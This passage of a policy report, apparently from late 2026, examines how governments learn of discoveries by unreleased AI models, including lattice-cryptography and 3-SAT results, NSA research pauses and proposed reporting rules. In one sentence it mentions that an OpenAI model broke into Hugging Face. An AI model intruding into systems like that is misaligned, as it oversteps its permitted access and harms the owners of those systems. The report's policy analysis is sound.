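Some people think a place near the president would give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, according to the Associated Press. Events in the spring support the point about prominence. CISA waited about nine weeks for Mythos Preview while the White House discussed access. Testers working beside the officials deciding on access could at least explain what a model could do before the decision was made. The Force also got developers' attention within days, which the center never had the authority to demand.

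When the White House is worried about a threat, the people who must act on it do not always find out. In December 1999, the customs inspector who caught the Los Angeles airport bomber apparently never heard about the White House's alarm. Several agencies blamed Cairncross's office for the delays and silence over Mythos. Moving testers closer to that office will help only if it passes on what they find.

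The center's budget has not grown yet, and the Associated Press still reported it as $10 million in November. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more funding and support, but Congress sets its budget. A larger budget might come with stronger expectations about what the center should find.

The arrangement depends on one president's interest and could also end under the next, as the 2023 reporting duty did. Neither the Force nor the informal reporting line is established by statute. The post of Director of National Intelligence is, but that office is shrinking. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would cut its staff by more than 40%.

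## Results from unreleased models, October to December 2026

Most federal testing of frontier models still depends on a planned release. For example, the 30-day review in the June order never starts for a model that stays inside the company. Developers use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI never planned to release one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The only regular reports on unreleased models that American rules require are California's summaries of internal risk.

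In autumn 2026 unreleased models also began to make discoveries that could affect people who would never use the models. An algorithm found by a model can be sent by email, even if the company keeps the model itself on its own servers. Officials therefore need to know what a company's internal models have found as well as what they can do.

A model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it would be far easier for governments to prevent a dangerous model than to contain one. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no company could prove that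 it had deleted every copy. Barnett is concerned with models capable of catastrophe and does not count existing models among them. But spies could copy any model whose weights they can reach, and they may have had months to try before a pre-release test.

### The attack on lattice cryptography

Much of the encryption on the internet uses RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one yet, but the US government has chosen replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy with the secret key but very hard with only a skewed description of the grid. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry keeps the keys short but might also help an attacker.

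On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. In theory that is a large advance. At the sizes in real use, however, the method is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves too slow to matter, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The three other papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative to the two standards.

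Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its assessment along with the papers. It estimated that breaking the encryption in use would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed a number only 36 digits long. The group still thought the attack would probably improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

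Officials understood this finding unusually well, partly because people can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it. Anthropic also supplied versions that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. To confirm a model's hacking ability, however, evaluators need the model itself, the right tools and enough time.

Keeping the work secret went less well. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) relays an account of a closed meeting at MIT in November, where researchers discussed the work Anthropic had shared. A cryptic post by an Anthropic researcher then added to rumours that the company had broken encryption. By 28 November, 12 days after the drafts went out, The Guardian was reporting that AI companies were holding back significant findings. *Cryptographers form review group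 in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) noted that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break when the review group announced itself that weekend.

Otto does not date the discovery, so the two weeks cover only review and publication. Anthropic had allowed more time before publishing results in the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using Mythos Preview greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that the company told HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before it published on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK, which no deployed system used, 17 hours after publication, although researchers had been able to test it for weaknesses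 since 2022 and it had passed two rounds of expert review.

### Unpublished discoveries about encryption in use

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's lattice papers, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that it was unclear that day whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers, but noted that the NSA mentioned several companies and had not changed its advice on the lattice standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Neither government has named the affected algorithms.

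| Date, 2026 | Lattice results | Unpublished discoveries and paused research |
|---|---|---|
| October | | Anthropic pauses cryptography research at the NSA's request (unnamed sources) |
| November | Researchers discuss the work at a closed meeting | Google largely stops its cryptography research (unnamed sources) |
| 16 November | Anthropic sends out drafts | |
| 30 November | Anthropic and the review group publish | The Information reports a pause at OpenAI |
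| 2 December | | Three US agencies announce the companies' disclosures |
| 3 December | NIST publishes its view | British officials confirm an undisclosed discovery |
| 5 December | | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement that names no algorithm |

Officials learned of these discoveries because the companies told them. The agencies have not announced when that happened or which office heard first. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the best available evidence, a Reuters report of 6 December. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. If they are right, the NSA knew that Anthropic's work was sensitive at least 32 days before the public warning, though it may not have known of any particular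 flaw by then. The pause also suggests that Claude found the lattice results by October, unless Anthropic exempted that work.

Some private companies knew more than the public did. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, was one of eight technology companies that endorsed the guidance the day it appeared. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something." In a post collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

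Others had to guess from the wording of the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The security writer Bruce Schneier later reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was broken. But Matishak and Martin point out that the listed methods aren't approved for US national security systems anyway, so listing them for removal may only repeat existing policy. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

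Because of this uncertainty, organisations received conflicting advice. Prince's advice treated RSA as unsafe, while the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to the new standards. An engineer at a water company who read both would not know whether to replace RSA this month or next year. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) fears that organisations will rush the change and cause outages, and gives a recent failure at the Federal Aviation Administration as a warning. However, naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and nobody can replace a flawed method across the whole internet in a few days.

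NIST, which sets the civilian standards, did not sign the warning of 2 December. It expressed confidence only in its post-quantum standards and named no older algorithm that the discoveries might affect. Soghoian notes that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. NIST's staff may not have known the details, which would be a serious case of fragmentation, or they may have known and kept quiet. The timetable suggests that they knew enough to act, but it doesn't show whether they knew the details.

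Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already found the same weaknesses. The agency employs many mathematicians and breaks foreign codes, so it could have known about them for years. If so, it learned from the companies' disclosures mainly that others could now find them too.

### A 3-SAT algorithm found on 16 October

Internal models got ahead of outside experts in complexity theory as well as cryptography. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer gets a list of conditions, each satisfied by any one of three true-or-false choices, and must decide whether some combination of choices satisfies them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of choices, *n*. An internal Claude model refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm that runs in 2<sup>o(n)</sup> time, where o(*n*) is a quantity that grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic reports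 in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that the model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input.

Anthropic published the algorithm before the end of that month, so the interval was at most 15 days. OpenAI had released its own refutation, by a different AI system, on 26 October. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

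No federal rule required either company to tell officials first. Officials would have had some reason to ask, because breaking a cipher amounts to solving a very large 3-SAT problem. The growth rate alone does not show whether the algorithm is fast enough to help at realistic sizes, just as the lattice attack was no use at the sizes people use. Someone would have had to do that analysis, and no agency is clearly responsible for reviewing new theorems for their effect on security.

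The near-simultaneous results also limit what a government could gain by asking one company to stay silent. If Anthropic had withheld its algorithm, OpenAI would still have published an equivalent result ten days after Claude's discovery.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its research speed

Much of what officials want to know about internal models is harder to determine than whether a proof is correct. One important question is how much AI already speeds up the development of better AI, which affects how long governments have to prepare for the next model. The companies have the best evidence on this.

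In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored unusually high, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

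The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers an interview published on 29 November. In it, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. An official might be alarmed by the interview alone but would probably see little urgency from the October report alone.

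Both accounts could be true. Suppose coding takes up half of a research team's time and all code changes are the same size. If AI saves time only on the 12% of changes that need no human, the team's work takes 6% less time, so the team gets about 1.06 times as much done. If AI also halves the time people spend on the other 88%, the work takes 28% less time, and the team gets about 1.39 times as much done. The share of changes that need a human is 88% in both cases. AI could also be a major factor while ability rises at a steady rate, if its help makes up for problems getting harder.

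The company's situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely. Officials could narrow down the explanations by asking how much time staff spend on comparable projects with and without AI, and how the index is defined. Neither a published report nor a press interview gives them a chance to ask.

### Reports and briefings on internal models

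One remedy is to require developers to tell the government when their staff start using a model that exceeds the company's previous best, and to describe its test results at regular intervals afterwards. This would revive part of President Biden's reporting rule but would not depend on how much computation was used in training. Under such a requirement, officials would have known that the models behind the autumn's discoveries existed.

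Reports on a fixed schedule would often have come too late for these discoveries. The two intervals whose start and end are known, for the lattice drafts and the 3-SAT algorithm, were about two weeks each. A report due every 91 days would fall inside a given 15-day interval only about 16% of the time, and a monthly report about half the time. Scheduled reports are better suited to gradual changes, such as a rise in DeepMind's index. A new attack on encryption needs a separate rule, with a deadline that runs from when staff confirm the finding.

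Such a rule would have to define a reportable finding. Under a narrow definition, Alder, the invented developer, might decide that an engineer's overnight success with one pump controller does not count. A very broad definition would give officials more results than they could review, since a single company can generate hundreds of millions of test transcripts. The burden on industry would be modest if the rule covered only the few frontier developers.

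Regular private briefings would cost less, could begin without a new law, and would let officials ask about contradictions like DeepMind's. But the company would still choose what to raise, and an official who did not know about the debugging tool could not ask about it. If nobody keeps notes, there is less for a spy to steal, but a later official can't check what the company disclosed. Written reports would provide that record, but a file describing unrepaired flaws in encryption would be among the most valuable things a foreign government could steal.

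*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 experts from companies, governments and civil society ranked possible improvements to AI security. They ranked trusted systems for sharing information about threats and incidents among AI companies, industry and government second in importance and sixth in value for money. The sample was small, the item concerned security threats more than new abilities, and some of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and governments.

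According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has a stricter plan that would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The rules would also limit customers' ability to use commercial AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the proposals to growing concern about AI's ability to find such weaknesses. The proposals would give officials early notice of the findings that release-based tests miss and let them discuss classified evidence with cleared industry staff.

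Industry and independent experts told Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that such controls would damage national security. One objection, which appears in the headline of Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, is that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". The 3-SAT case supports this objection. Requiring clearances would also exclude most foreign researchers, because the government generally grants clearances only to citizens. A pause in research reduces what officials can learn, because a company that has stopped looking for weaknesses cannot report new ones, and researchers abroad can continue looking.

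The NSA's two jobs can also conflict, because unrepaired flaws can help it read foreign communications. The government decides whether to disclose flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks favours secrecy. He would prefer officials to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST representing the government. That would help small organisations most, but it might make companies more reluctant to share details, and November's rumours began after only a limited circle had seen the lattice work.

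Having more experts review results would also ease the government's shortage of expertise. Encryption results are probably the easiest to review, because the NSA and NIST both employ cryptographers and Anthropic's reviewers could check a finished proof. Checking a claim that an internal model had improved a method for making a toxin would require different specialists and might require laboratory work. The testing center has a small budget, so a law that sent it many more reports without adding staff could leave the important ones unread.

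*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be illegal. The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and some models that anyone can already download exceed it. Officials would learn of every large model before training began, but approval would not tell them what staff later discovered with the model. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to stop development. They acknowledge that it would impose costs on industry, give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.
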